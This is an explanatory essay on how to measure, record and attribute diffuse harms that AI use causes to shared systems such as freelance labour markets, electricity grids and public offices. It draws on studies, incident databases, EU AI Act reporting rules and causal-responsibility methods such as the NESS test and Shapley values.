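# Measuring AI Harms to Shared Systems

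## What is harm to a shared system?

Artificial intelligence affects individuals as well as systems that many people share, such as electricity grids, labour markets, the public web and volunteer-written encyclopedias. Damage to one of these systems can be large in total even when no individual can show that they lost anything. Writers on AI have called such damage societal, systemic or accumulative harm. Measuring it raises questions that measuring an ordinary injury does not, starting with what has got worse and what to compare it with.

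The online labour market Freelancer.com is a well-documented case. Employers there post short jobs, such as building a website, and workers bid with a price and a cover letter. In April 2023 the platform gave members on its more expensive plans a button that writes a cover letter tailored to the job post. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined 5.8 million bids from the months before and after the launch. Before it, workers whose letters closely matched the job post were more likely to get a callback, meaning a private conversation with the employer. After it, that link was 52% weaker. The link was 36% weaker even among letters written without the button, though some of those workers may have used ChatGPT instead. Employers could not see who had used the button, and they seem to have given less weight to all tailored letters.

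So people who still tailored their own applications lost part of the return on that work. This loss is visible across millions of bids but can't be identified in any single one. The average job drew about 51 bids, and only about 7% of bids led to a callback. A careful writer who heard nothing in June had probably heard nothing from most employers in March either, and has no way to show that the button caused any particular silence.

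This market is a shared system: a resource, market, institution or infrastructure that many people depend on and no single user controls. The strength of the link between letters and callbacks is an indicator, a number that tracks the system's condition but not the cause of a change. Treating the change as damage also requires a baseline, which is an estimate of the system's condition if the AI activity in question had not taken place. The baseline is not the same as the market's condition before the button appeared, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks earlier and some of the weakening might have happened anyway. Attribution is the further step of assigning a stated part of the change to a cause or a party.

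European environmental law has used similar ideas for two decades. The European Union's *Directive 2004/35/EC* (2004), on environmental liability, defines damage as "a measurable adverse change in a natural resource" or a measurable impairment of what the resource provides. The baseline for comparison is the condition the resource would have been in without the damage, estimated from the best information available. Neither definition mentions a victim, and the directive gives private parties no right to compensation.

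Economists study the same problem as an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision that produced it. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, trace the idea to the economist Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 used industrial smoke as an example and proposed taxes as a remedy. A worker who clicks the button does not bear the effect the click has on other people's letters. Harm to a shared system is an externality that spreads through something everybody uses, rather than falling on an obvious victim such as the neighbour whose washing one chimney blackens. Making the producer pay is difficult in practice because nobody can charge an actor for a harm without first tracing it to that actor, a problem central to the account of AI agents in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

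### Individual, collective and societal harm

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and sorts AI harms by whose interest is set back. Suppose an organisation uses a facial recognition system that is biased against people of colour. A person who suffers discrimination as a result has suffered individual harm. Collective harm is the total harm to all the people of colour whom the system treats this way, most of whom are strangers to one another. Societal harm is the setback to everyone's interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and it affects even white people and people the system never scans.

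"Group harm" is a clearer name than "collective harm" for the sum of the members' losses, because "collective harm" could also mean harm to society. Harm to a shared system is a worsening of the system's condition against a stated baseline, whether or not any person can show a loss of their own. This definition is close to Smuha's societal harm, but it drops wrongfulness, because a data centre that breaks no law can still strain a grid, and it adds a baseline, which ties the term to things that someone could measure. Smuha concedes that equality, democracy and the rule of law, the examples Smuha gives, are harder to measure than an oil spill, but the World Justice Project's Rule of Law Index shows that even an abstract interest can be broken into parts and scored. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, uses a cruder rule and classifies any harm that "exists only in aggregate"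 as systemic, though incident databases may not capture much of this harm.

### Why nobody sues

EU law on AI-related harm relies mainly on individuals to challenge what was done to them. Smuha gives three reasons why individuals rarely challenge harms to shared systems.

The knowledge gap arises because AI systems and the ways companies use them are opaque. People often do not know they have lost anything, and those who suspect it cannot establish the cause. A bidder on Freelancer.com, for example, sees only that no employer wrote back.

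Smuha also describes a threshold problem, in which each person's loss is too small to be worth pursuing. If a million people each lose $5 and a claim costs $500 to bring, no sensible person will bring one, and the $5 million in losses goes uncompensated.

Smuha's third obstacle, egocentrism, is that people consent to a harmful practice because they gain from it. In the paper's example, someone accepts a privacy notice in exchange for a service, and their personal data then helps a campaign manipulate voters who accepted nothing. The cover letters also fit. Access to the button was associated with a 5% relative rise in a worker's chance of a callback, according to Cui and colleagues, who regard that estimate as only suggestive. If it is right, each user had a reason to keep clicking even as the clicks reduced the value of everyone's letters. This looks like the hardest obstacle to overcome.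 Disclosure rules can narrow a knowledge gap and class actions can pool small claims, but neither helps much when the people taking part in the practice are content with what they get from it.

Harm to a shared system often appears long after the conduct that caused it, and it tends to come from repetition. It also passes through what Smuha and others call "many hands" (component makers, deploying organisations, and networks of both). Tests of causation that suit one wrongdoer and one victim work poorly for this kind of harm.

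### Stocks, thresholds and variety

Shared systems do not all deteriorate in the same way, and the manner of it decides what to measure.

Some shared systems are stocks that people fill and drain. Imagine a public archive of 100,000 correct answers to technical questions. Volunteers add 10,000 a year and 8,000 go out of date, so it grows by 2,000 a year. If AI assistants draw volunteers away and additions fall to 5,000, the archive shrinks by 3,000 a year and holds 70,000 answers after ten years. Without the assistants it would have grown to 120,000, so the harm is 50,000 answers, not the 30,000 lost since the start. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), a theoretical model, treats society's ability to check AI output as a stock of this kind. In the model, people who hand their thinking to an AI system consider how the lost practice will hurt them later, but not how it hurts others to have one fewer person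 who can catch mistakes. No single act of this sort breaks a rule, and *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) singles out this feature as making accumulative harms hard to assess.

Other systems show no visible effect from added load until it exceeds their capacity. For example, suppose a public office can process 100 applications a day and receives 90. If ten people each use an AI tool to file one extra application per day, the office runs at exactly its limit. If ten more people do the same, the backlog grows by 10 a day. After 30 working days, 300 applications are waiting, and everybody who applies waits three days, including those who never used the tool. Both groups did the same thing, but the backlog began only when the second group was added. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes the general danger that AI makes existing actions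 easy enough to overwhelm systems built for human-scale input. (Smuha's threshold problem is unrelated and concerns the burden of complaining.) In this example, spare capacity gives earlier warning than waiting time, which stays at zero until the backlog begins.

Loss of variety is the least obvious harm to a shared system. If three editors check the same text, each misses 10% of the errors, and their misses are independent, about 1 error in 1,000 gets past all of them (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three come to rely on the same checking software and miss the same errors, 100 in 1,000 get through. Each editor is still 90% accurate, so the problem shows up only when their missed errors are compared, not when each editor is audited alone.

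Real cases mix these. On Freelancer.com, the button improved weak letters more than strong ones. This made letters more alike, and employers had learned about applicants from the differences between them.

### Is it only a sum of harms to individuals?

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, would have objected to a separate category of societal harm. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he called the community a "fictitious body" whose interest is "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it". On this view, if people care about living in an equal society, that is one of each person's interests, and no separate harm to society remains once the harms to every person's interests have been counted.

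The labour market seems to bear this out. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) also used Freelancer.com data. They estimated a model of how employers and workers behaved before language models, then simulated the same market with cover letters that carry no information. The total surplus, which is the combined gain to workers and employers from trading, fell by 1%. That figure is the sum of individual workers' and employers' gains and losses.

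The best reply comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor's essay "Irreducibly Social Goods". As *Charles Taylor's langue parole and Alasdair MacIntyre's networks of giving and receiving* summarises it, Taylor claims that one cannot fully describe certain goods by reference to particular individuals. An ordinary public good, such as a flood wall, may protect a thousand houses, but one can say what it does for one house, and it would do the same if the other 999 were empty. Nobody can say what a language does for a speaker with no one to talk to. The informativeness of cover letters is more like the language. A tailored letter was evidence of ability because abler workers found tailoring easier and did more of it. This depends on how applicants differ from one another, so it cannot be divided into a share for each applicant. Privacy may be similar. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual*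 (Thomas and Bartolo, 2022) quotes the writer Maciej Ceglowski's view that "ambient privacy" belongs to the world around people and not to the people or their data.

Bentham could answer that although some goods exist only between people, as Taylor shows, it does not follow that their value goes to anyone except people. The two positions are closer than they look, because explaining society through individuals does not require treating them as self-sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* distinguishes that method from atomism, the view that individual psychology is complete before any society exists, and notes that the method leaves room for an "irreducibly social dimension" in human psychology. Taylor seems right about how to describe such goods, but it remains open whether they also have value beyond what they are worth to individuals.

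Measuring harm to a shared system starts with the system, whether or not the harm is just the sum of its members' losses. Even if it is a sum, nobody can find it by asking the members and adding up their answers, because most do not know what they lost and some, such as next year's bidders, have not arrived yet. Galdin and Silbert needed a model of the whole market before they could estimate anyone's loss.

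The dispute does affect the total harm an assessor reports. Suppose an assessor records both the decline in what letters reveal and the income that workers lost because of it. A follower of Bentham would say that adding the two counts one harm twice, while a follower of Taylor would say that leaving out the decline undercounts the harm. If the system deteriorates but no one is worse off, now or later, only Taylor's follower would report a harm. The safest practice is to report the system's condition and people's losses on separate lines, without adding them together.

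### When a change is a harm

The 52% fall on Freelancer.com is a change in an indicator, and it may not be a harm. Cui and colleagues looked for consequences, but the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project stayed level, and so did wages. Employers instead relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose link with callbacks grew 22% stronger. This could hurt newcomers without reviews, but the paper does not establish that it did, and its data stop five months after the launch.

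Galdin and Silbert find greater harm. In their simulation, employers hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and workers' surplus falls by 4% while employers gain slightly. These results are compatible with Cui and colleagues' because the simulation removes the signal entirely and holds everything else as it was before language models, whereas the real market lost part of a signal and adapted. Cui and colleagues are therefore the better guide to what happened in 2023, while the simulation is more useful for judging what could be lost if letters stop carrying information altogether. The switch to reputation scores is limited reassurance, since Galdin and Silbert also estimate that workers' visible characteristics, including reputation, account for only about 3% of the variation in ability. A market can therefore fill as many jobs as before but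 with less suitable workers.

Some changes are too small to matter. Under the European Union's directive, a decline in a species or habitat need not count as significant if it is smaller than the normal natural fluctuation. Indicators of social systems also fluctuate, but there is usually less past data to show what is normal. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) argues that whoever designs a measurement should justify the point at which a difference becomes a harm.

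Measuring harm to a shared system also means counting the benefits to it. The 4% loss to workers is already a net figure, since it includes the effort that workers in the simulation save by no longer writing letters. Leaving out that saving would overstate the harm. Sometimes a single number combines benefits and harms. Thomas and Bartolo report that the number of people receiving US unemployment benefits fell by 40% in the three weeks after the facial identification service ID.me was introduced. That drop presumably includes some fraudsters, whose removal helps the benefit system, but it also includes people like Bill Baine, whose face the software failed to recognise and who went months without payments, and the figure alone doesn't show how many people were in each group.

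Netting gains against losses can mislead. A 1% fall in total surplus sounds trivial, but it hides a large shift of work from more able to less able workers. A gain elsewhere doesn't repair the harmed system either. Faster programming with language models is relevant to whether the technology is worth having, but not to whether cover letters still work. The comparison is also uneven from the start, because researchers have catalogued hundreds of specific AI harms but, as of 2025, had not agreed on any classification of the benefits.

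## Do existing records of AI harm capture it?

Most public knowledge of AI going wrong comes from three databases. Editors compile two of them, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, from press articles and other public reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the third. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the OECD uses language models to decide whether clusters of news articles about the same event describe an AI incident. A typical record lists the date, the event, the AI system and who was harmed.

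Slow damage from many sources fits this form badly. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the databases' definitions. The AI Incident Database's definition covers "an alleged harm or near harm event", and AIAAIC's specifies a "sudden" event. Only the OECD's definition clearly allows for gradual damage. It covers "an event, circumstance or series of events" involving one or more AI systems, and it includes harm to communities. But the OECD's database is built from news reports, so it records gradual damage only if the news covers it.

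The weakening of cover letters on Freelancer.com would be hard to record as an incident. *Whose Risks Count?* pools all three databases and publishes the codebook it used to label the incidents. Under that codebook, an incident starts when the harm starts, which is normally not when a product launches, but nobody can name the day employers stopped trusting letters. Coders must also identify which living entity suffered. They can answer "society" if the records or articles support it, but there was little to write about until Cui and colleagues had analysed the bids.

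The problem is worse when many actors contribute to the harm. The codebook keeps "the same harm by different actors" separate, which is sensible for counting events because a wrong merger erases one of them. But it also splits the damage to a shared system across many incidents. If forty companies each release a tool that floods the same public office with applications, the result is up to forty small incidents and no entry for the backlog they cause together. Sidhu and colleagues list counting harm spread over many people or deployments as an unsolved problem.

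Sidhu and colleagues also point out that the companies behind an AI system may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, so detection depends on reports from the people affected, who often don't know they have lost anything. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, notes that slow harms such as growing dependency "rarely produce a discrete reportable event". Database counts are a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of AI harm, but for harm to shared systems the bound may be too low to be very useful.

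### What companies tell investors

Companies' own disclosures might fill the gap. In the United States, companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks in regular filings, and they can be liable for misleading statements. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's securities. Under this standard, called financial materiality, companies have to report harm to outsiders only if it threatens to cost them money. Defenders of the standard expect that most serious harms eventually will, through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. Impact materiality would require companies to disclose harm to others even if it never costs them anything, and double materiality combines the two standards.

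*Whose Risks Count?*, by Allmendinger and colleagues, tested the defenders' expectation. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents recorded between January 2016 and September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned each incident one of the 24 risk types in the MIT AI Risk Repository and had to support every label with a quotation. On a sample of 100 incidents, its labels agreed closely with a human coder's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The same model labelled the passages about AI in the filings. For the 1,901 incidents involving a company with filings both before and after the event, the researchers checked whether the company had named that risk type before the incident and whether it did so in its next filing.

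For 950 of the 1,901 incidents, or half, the company did not name the risk type either before or after the incident. It named the type both before and after for 845 incidents, only after for 99, and only before for 7.

Even this count is generous, because it includes vague statements. For example, Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as covering an incident in which its Bing chatbot made things up. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases.

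The average hides a large split. Companies named the risk type for 67% of system failures, meaning security flaws, false or misleading output, and systems that perform unreliably. For social system harms the figure was 2%, or 4 incidents out of 169. The study defines social system harms as three of the 24 risk types:

- pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality
- disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale
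- power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits

This category differs from harm to a shared system. It excludes environmental damage and declining job quality, which are separate risk types, so strain on an electricity grid wouldn't count. It also includes some incidents with identifiable victims, and coders judged that society as a whole was the injured party in only 63 of the 169 incidents.

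Two incidents at Alphabet, Google's parent company, illustrate the split. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. In its filings, Alphabet listed harmful content as a risk both before and after the Gemini incident, but it never listed the kind of harm the search changes caused.

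The 2% figure depends partly on how finely the risks are divided. With 24 types, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers does not count as disclosing damage to the information ecosystem. When Allmendinger and colleagues merged the types into seven broad domains, such a warning did count, and the undisclosed share of social system harms fell from 98% to 58%. The share for system failures stayed at 33%, so a smaller gap remained. The finer categories still seem better here, because a wrong answer to one user and a decline in what the public can find out are different harms.

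Companies disclosed 1% of social system harms in advance. Shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents within a year would raise that figure to 29%, so the gap doesn't arise because these companies disclose little about AI in general either.

The results are less clear by "impact layer", the place where a harm first arises. The undisclosed share was 44% for harms arising in the AI system's own output or behaviour, 58% for those arising in people's use of it, and only slightly higher, at 60%, for those arising in wider systems such as labour markets or the information ecosystem. Of the 315 incidents in the wider-systems layer, 103 were social system harms, nearly all undisclosed. Among the other 212, the undisclosed share was about 42%, no higher than for harms arising in the AI system's own output or behaviour.

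Diffuseness alone does not seem to keep a harm out of the filings. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that disclosure depends on whether anyone can make the company pay. People who suffer discrimination or a privacy breach can complain or sue, and companies named those risks more often, though still for fewer than half of the incidents. A polluted information environment rarely gives anyone a claim. This explanation fits the numbers, but the study measured disclosures, not costs, so some companies may have borne a cost without disclosing it.

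The sample is also lopsided. Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents, and firms that do not file with the SEC are missing, including OpenAI, which had more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. A more serious problem for measuring harm to shared systems is that the sample includes only incidents already recorded in a database, so damage that never became an event is missing from both sides of the comparison.

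European sustainability reporting already requires double materiality, but none of the ten topics in the standards specifically addresses AI, and companies are less likely to treat harm to affected communities as material than harm to workers or consumers. In the case of the forty companies and the public office, each company could also honestly conclude that its own contribution to the backlog was minor.

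### What researchers have built measures for

Measurement could detect harm that nobody reports. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collects 791 measures of how well AI systems meet ethical principles from 257 computing papers and sorts them by the harm they relate to.

| Type of harm | Measures | What they typically track |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 231 | Privacy leaks, undue influence on users |
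| Social system | 205 | Whether people can understand the system, energy use |
| Allocative | 198 | Who gets loans and other opportunities |
| Representational | 104 | Stereotypes, missing groups |
| Quality of service | 53 | Worse performance for some groups |

At first sight 205 measures of social system harm looks like a healthy supply. But all of them concern either loss of information or environmental harm, and none concerns cultural, socio-economic or political harm. About two thirds are measures of transparency, such as how well users believe they understand a model, or how faithfully an explanation reflects what the model did. These are useful things to know about a product. They say nothing about the condition of a labour market or of the news. (The phrase "social system harm" also means different things in the two studies: Allmendinger and colleagues leave out environmental damage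 and include political disinformation.)

The environmental measures come closest to what is needed, because many of them track the energy use or carbon emissions of a whole AI system. But they record only the load one system puts on the grid, not the state of the grid itself.

The other gap is in tracking change over time. An indicator of a shared system is little use without repeated readings and a baseline, yet Rismani and colleagues found no paper that discussed how its measures could support long-term monitoring, although a few did track energy or emissions through training and deployment. Only 27% of the measures had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. The researchers stopped collecting papers in February 2024, so newer measures are missing, but the shortage they found was large.

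### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act goes further than voluntary measurement. It obliges some companies to report a "serious incident", which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full: an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
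- serious harm to property or the environment

The OECD's wording is close to the Act's, but only the OECD's refers to "one or more AI systems" and includes harm to communities. On a plain reading of the Act, a labour market that works less well is not a serious incident unless someone's fundamental rights are breached. A grid with less spare capacity isn't one either, and a blackout that engineers fix by evening would probably not count as irreversible.

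*Article 73* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, to notify the authorities within 2 days of a serious infrastructure disruption, 10 days of a death and 15 days otherwise. The Act does not require them to tell the public.

The reporting duty in Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force a few days earlier. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), it postpones the main obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The delay covers only Chapter III of the Act, so it does not extend to Article 73, which is in a later chapter. But the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in Chapter III, so it is unclear how much the reporting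 duty can achieve before the delay ends.

Article 73 also covers "widespread infringements", which are breaches of EU law that harm people's collective interests across several member states, according to the European Commission's draft guidance on the reporting duty, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025). This category is the closest the reporting rules come to covering harm without an individual victim, but it includes only breaches of the law, and much damage to shared systems is legal.

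The Act sets separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of these models. The risk must be able to spread at scale across the value chain and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) lists disruption of critical sectors and damage to democratic processes among the risks named in the Act. The law is therefore clearly intended to protect shared systems, among other things.

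Providers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, according to the schedule in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code is a voluntary way to comply. Its reporting deadlines include 2 days for a serious and irreversible infrastructure disruption and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP's summary.

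The word "capabilities" narrows this considerably. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, the experts who led the drafting say they expected only 5 to 15 providers to fall under these duties. They want enforcement to cover only risks specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Yet damage to shared systems often comes from ordinary abilities used in enormous volume, such as writing passable cover letters, which models no longer considered advanced could already do.

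Under these rules, the combined harm from many providers does not itself trigger reporting or assessment. Each duty falls on one provider and starts from its own system or model, and the code's signatories promise to assess risks "stemming from the model". The rules could arguably reach a little further, because an AI system can lead to a serious incident "indirectly", which might include adding to a load that others also add to. The code also asks signatories to consider how current rates of adoption might continue, so a provider could examine how its own model would affect a shared system if use kept growing.

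But suppose a system can absorb 10% more load and five providers each add 3%. Each provider can correctly report that its own model stays within the limit, even though together they exceed it by 5 percentage points. The AI Office hears from all five and is the obvious body to add up the loads, but no provider has to send it a serious-incident report until something on the list above has happened.

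## When many parties contribute, how much of the harm did each one cause?

If the five providers overload the system, how much each should pay for the damage depends on how we define causing it. A smaller example shows how much the definition matters. An electricity grid can carry 100 units of load, and existing customers use 80. Companies A, B and C then connect data centres that add 15, 10 and 10 units. The load reaches 115 and the grid fails, at a cost of $12 million. The cost would be the same for an overload of any size.

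Four common methods give four different results:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | $12m | 0 | 0 |
| Division by load | $5.1m | $3.4m | $3.4m |
| Shapley value | $8m | $2m | $2m |
| Degree of responsibility (a grade, not a payment) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

### Redundant causes

Courts generally start from the but-for test, under which something caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. Without A, the load would have been 80 + 10 + 10 = 100, which the grid can just carry, so A caused the failure. Without B, the load would still have been 105, which is too much for the grid, and the same is true of C. Under this test, A is the only cause and pays all the damages. Yet if B and C had both been absent, the load would have been 95 and the grid would have held.

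Sometimes the test finds no cause. If all three companies had added 15 units, the load would have been 125, and removing any one company would have left it at 110, still enough to cause the harm. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern give the example of an election that a candidate wins 11–0, where no single vote changed the result. Both cases involve redundancy, meaning that the causes are more than enough to produce the outcome. Redundancy is normal in harms to shared systems because they usually have many contributors.

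In the 1980s, the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a solution called the NESS test (necessary element of a sufficient set). Under this test, B is a cause if some set of conditions that were actually present was enough for the harm but would not have been enough without B. Existing demand, A and B add up to 105, which is enough, but without B the total is only 95, so B is a cause. C is a cause for the same reason, in the set made up of existing demand, A and C. A belongs to both sets. When all three companies each add 15 units, any two of them are enough, so all three are causes.

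The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl reached a similar result by a different method. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares their method with Wright's. They describe a situation as a set of variables, with equations for how each depends on the others. Then they ask whether the outcome depends on a given factor under some contingency, which may differ from what happened. For B, the contingency is that C never connects. The load is then 105 with B and 95 without, so the failure depends on B. A further condition rules out contingencies that change the outcome on their own. With C absent and B connected, the grid must still fail, and it does.

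The equations help most when one cause produces the harm before another can. Suppose the loads from A and B make the grid fail at noon, and C had planned to switch on at one o'clock. C did not cause the failure, although A and C together would have been enough to cause one. The but-for test wrongly concludes that B was not a cause either, because without B the grid would still have failed an hour later. A Halpern-Pearl model can include a variable for whether C's load ever reached a working grid. It never did, and with that fact held fixed, the failure depends on B but not on C. The NESS test gives the same answer if the user requires every element of the sufficient set to have been in place at noon.

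The result depends on which variables the modeller includes. In an example Chockler and Halpern use, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Both count as causes if the model records only who threw, but only Suzy does if it also records whose rock hit. The result also depends on which contingencies the definition allows. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) sets out a stricter definition that holds other factors only at their actual values. Under that definition, A is still a cause of the grid failure, but B and C are a cause only as a pair, because removing either one alone changes nothing.

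### Dividing the bill

All these tests show only whether a party caused the harm. A company that files one extra application with an overwhelmed public office can be a cause of the backlog just as much as one that files a thousand, so the tests can't determine how much each should pay.

The simplest way to calculate each company's share is to divide by load. The newcomers add 35 units in total, so A pays 15/35 of $12 million, about $5.1 million, and B and C each pay 10/35, about $3.4 million. This method requires only a meter reading for each company, but it ignores how the grid fails. The failure required A's 15 units and the 10 units from either B or C, but not both.

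The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, takes this into account. As *Shapley Revisited* (2025) explains, it is the average of what a participant adds over every order in which the participants could join. With three companies there are six orders:

| Order of joining | Load after each joins | Who causes the overload |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 95, 105, 115 | B |
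| A, C, B | 95, 105, 115 | C |
| B, A, C | 90, 105, 115 | A |
| B, C, A | 90, 100, 115 | A |
| C, A, B | 90, 105, 115 | A |
| C, B, A | 90, 100, 115 | A |

A pushes the grid over its limit in four of the six possible orders, so its share is 4/6 of $12 million, or $8 million. B and C each do so in one order, so their shares are $2 million each. The order in which the companies actually connected doesn't affect these shares.

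The main argument for the Shapley value is mathematical. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) proposes three conditions for dividing a group's blame and cites a 1985 proof that only the Shapley value meets them all. Efficiency means the shares add up to the group's total blame. Symmetry means two parties get equal shares if adding either one makes the same difference to every combination of the others. Strong monotonicity means a party's share does not fall if adding it makes at least as much difference as before to every combination of the others.

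Symmetry has a consequence that some people will dislike, even though these conditions all sound reasonable. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100. The porch can bear only 999 pounds, so it collapses. Neither load would have collapsed it alone, so the Shapley value splits the harm equally between the two people. Dividing the harm by weight splits it nine to one, and Chockler and Halpern report an intuition that the person who dumped 900 pounds bears more responsibility. Someone who shares that intuition has to reject symmetry in this sense.

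The Shapley value also depends on who counts as a party. The $8 million figure for A treats existing customers as part of the background, as though they had a right to their 80 units. If they count as a fourth party, the shares become $5 million for them, $5 million for A and $1 million each for B and C. The shares also change if A legally splits into two firms with 7.5 units each. Any three of the four newcomers then overload the grid but no two do, so each pays $3 million, and A's owners pay $6 million in total instead of $8 million. If the harm were divided by load, the split would not change what they pay.

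The calculation also grows quickly with the number of companies. Three companies can join in 6 orders, but the forty companies flooding a public office could join in about 8 × 10^47. Faster methods exist for some structures. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) derives one for losses that spread from one party to the next, and the method's weights match the Shapley value of a related game. Finding out what each combination of companies would have done to the system is often harder than adding up the results.

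The choice of method matters less as contributors become more alike. If 35 companies had each added one unit, both methods would assign each company about $343,000. Division by load seems good enough for many small, similar users. The Shapley value is worth the extra work when a few large parties dominate, and in that case the rules should treat companies under common ownership as one.

Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the outcome to depend on that party. The failure already depends on A, so k is 0 and A's degree is 1. It would depend on B if C were absent, and on C if B were absent, so k is 1 for each and each has a degree of 1/2. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before a given voter's vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

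The degrees for A, B and C add up to 2, so charging each company its degree times the cost would collect $24 million for $12 million of damage. The degrees are grades, and *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out that they are meant for comparing situations, whereas Shapley-type values compare the parties within one. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016), the degrees qualitatively match how people assign responsibility. But they are coarse, since a voter for the winner has degree 1 whether the vote was 1–0 or 100–99. A regulator could still use them to find the companies that could have prevented a failure on their own.

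Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which, unlike degree of responsibility, depends on what a party knew. It is the party's average degree of responsibility across the situations it thought possible, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. Suppose B knew that A was connecting and thought there was a 50% chance that C would too. B's degree of responsibility would be 1/2 if C connected and 1 if C didn't, so its degree of blame is 3/4. If B had been sure that neither A nor C would connect, its degree of blame would be zero. They note that a court may care more about what a party should have known, and B could have asked the grid operator.

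### Contributions that seem to make no difference

B can correctly say that the grid would have failed anyway, and so can C. Philosophers have argued for half a century over whether this excuses them.

In Jonathan Glover's 1975 example, a hundred bandits come upon a hundred villagers, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one villager's bowl, each has plainly harmed somebody. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice any one bandit's theft, but all the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice must still count as a fraction of a noticeable one.

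Derek Parfit developed the problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one case, a thousand people each turn the dial of an electric shock machine by one notch. The victim cannot feel any single notch, but together they cause agony. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act alone harms nobody. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks who is in the set. A person whose notch made no difference can claim not to belong to the group that did the harm, and Parfit later conceded that the rules for deciding who belongs had failed.

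The NESS test fills that gap for the grid. *Brian Hedden on consequentialism and collective action* (2020) points out that someone who cannot trigger a harm alone may still belong to a group just large enough to do so. B belongs to such a group with A. This doesn't settle the dial case, where it is unclear whether harm begins at any particular point.

#### Kagan's expected-effect argument

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) defends the view that only consequences matter and argues that the excuse that one person's act makes no difference usually rests on a mistake about probability. In his example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time 25 are sold. Most purchases change nothing, but each shopper has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more birds. On average, each purchase adds one bird to the butcher's orders, the same as if he replaced each chicken individually.

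The chance that a purchase makes a difference does not depend on the shopper's place in line. If 67 chickens are sold in a day, no purchase made a difference, since 66 sales would also have led to two new crates. If 50 are sold, every purchase made a difference, since 49 sales would have led to only one. A shopper who has no idea what the day's total will be has a 1 in 25 chance of making a difference.

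The argument that the grid would have failed anyway excuses B less than it first appears to, because B can make it only after the event. Suppose A is certain to connect and there is a 1 in 4 chance that C will drop out. If C drops out, B's load raises the total from 95 to 105 and the grid fails. So B's decision to connect has an expected cost of a quarter of $12 million, or $3 million.

Kagan denies that such a case is possible. He argues that if we ask the victim "Are you in pain?" at every setting of the dial, the answer is no at the start and yes at the end, so it must change at some notch, and that notch makes a perceptible difference. This resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, agrees with Nefsky that Kagan's reasoning has serious flaws but argues that the leading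 theories of vagueness still imply a threshold.

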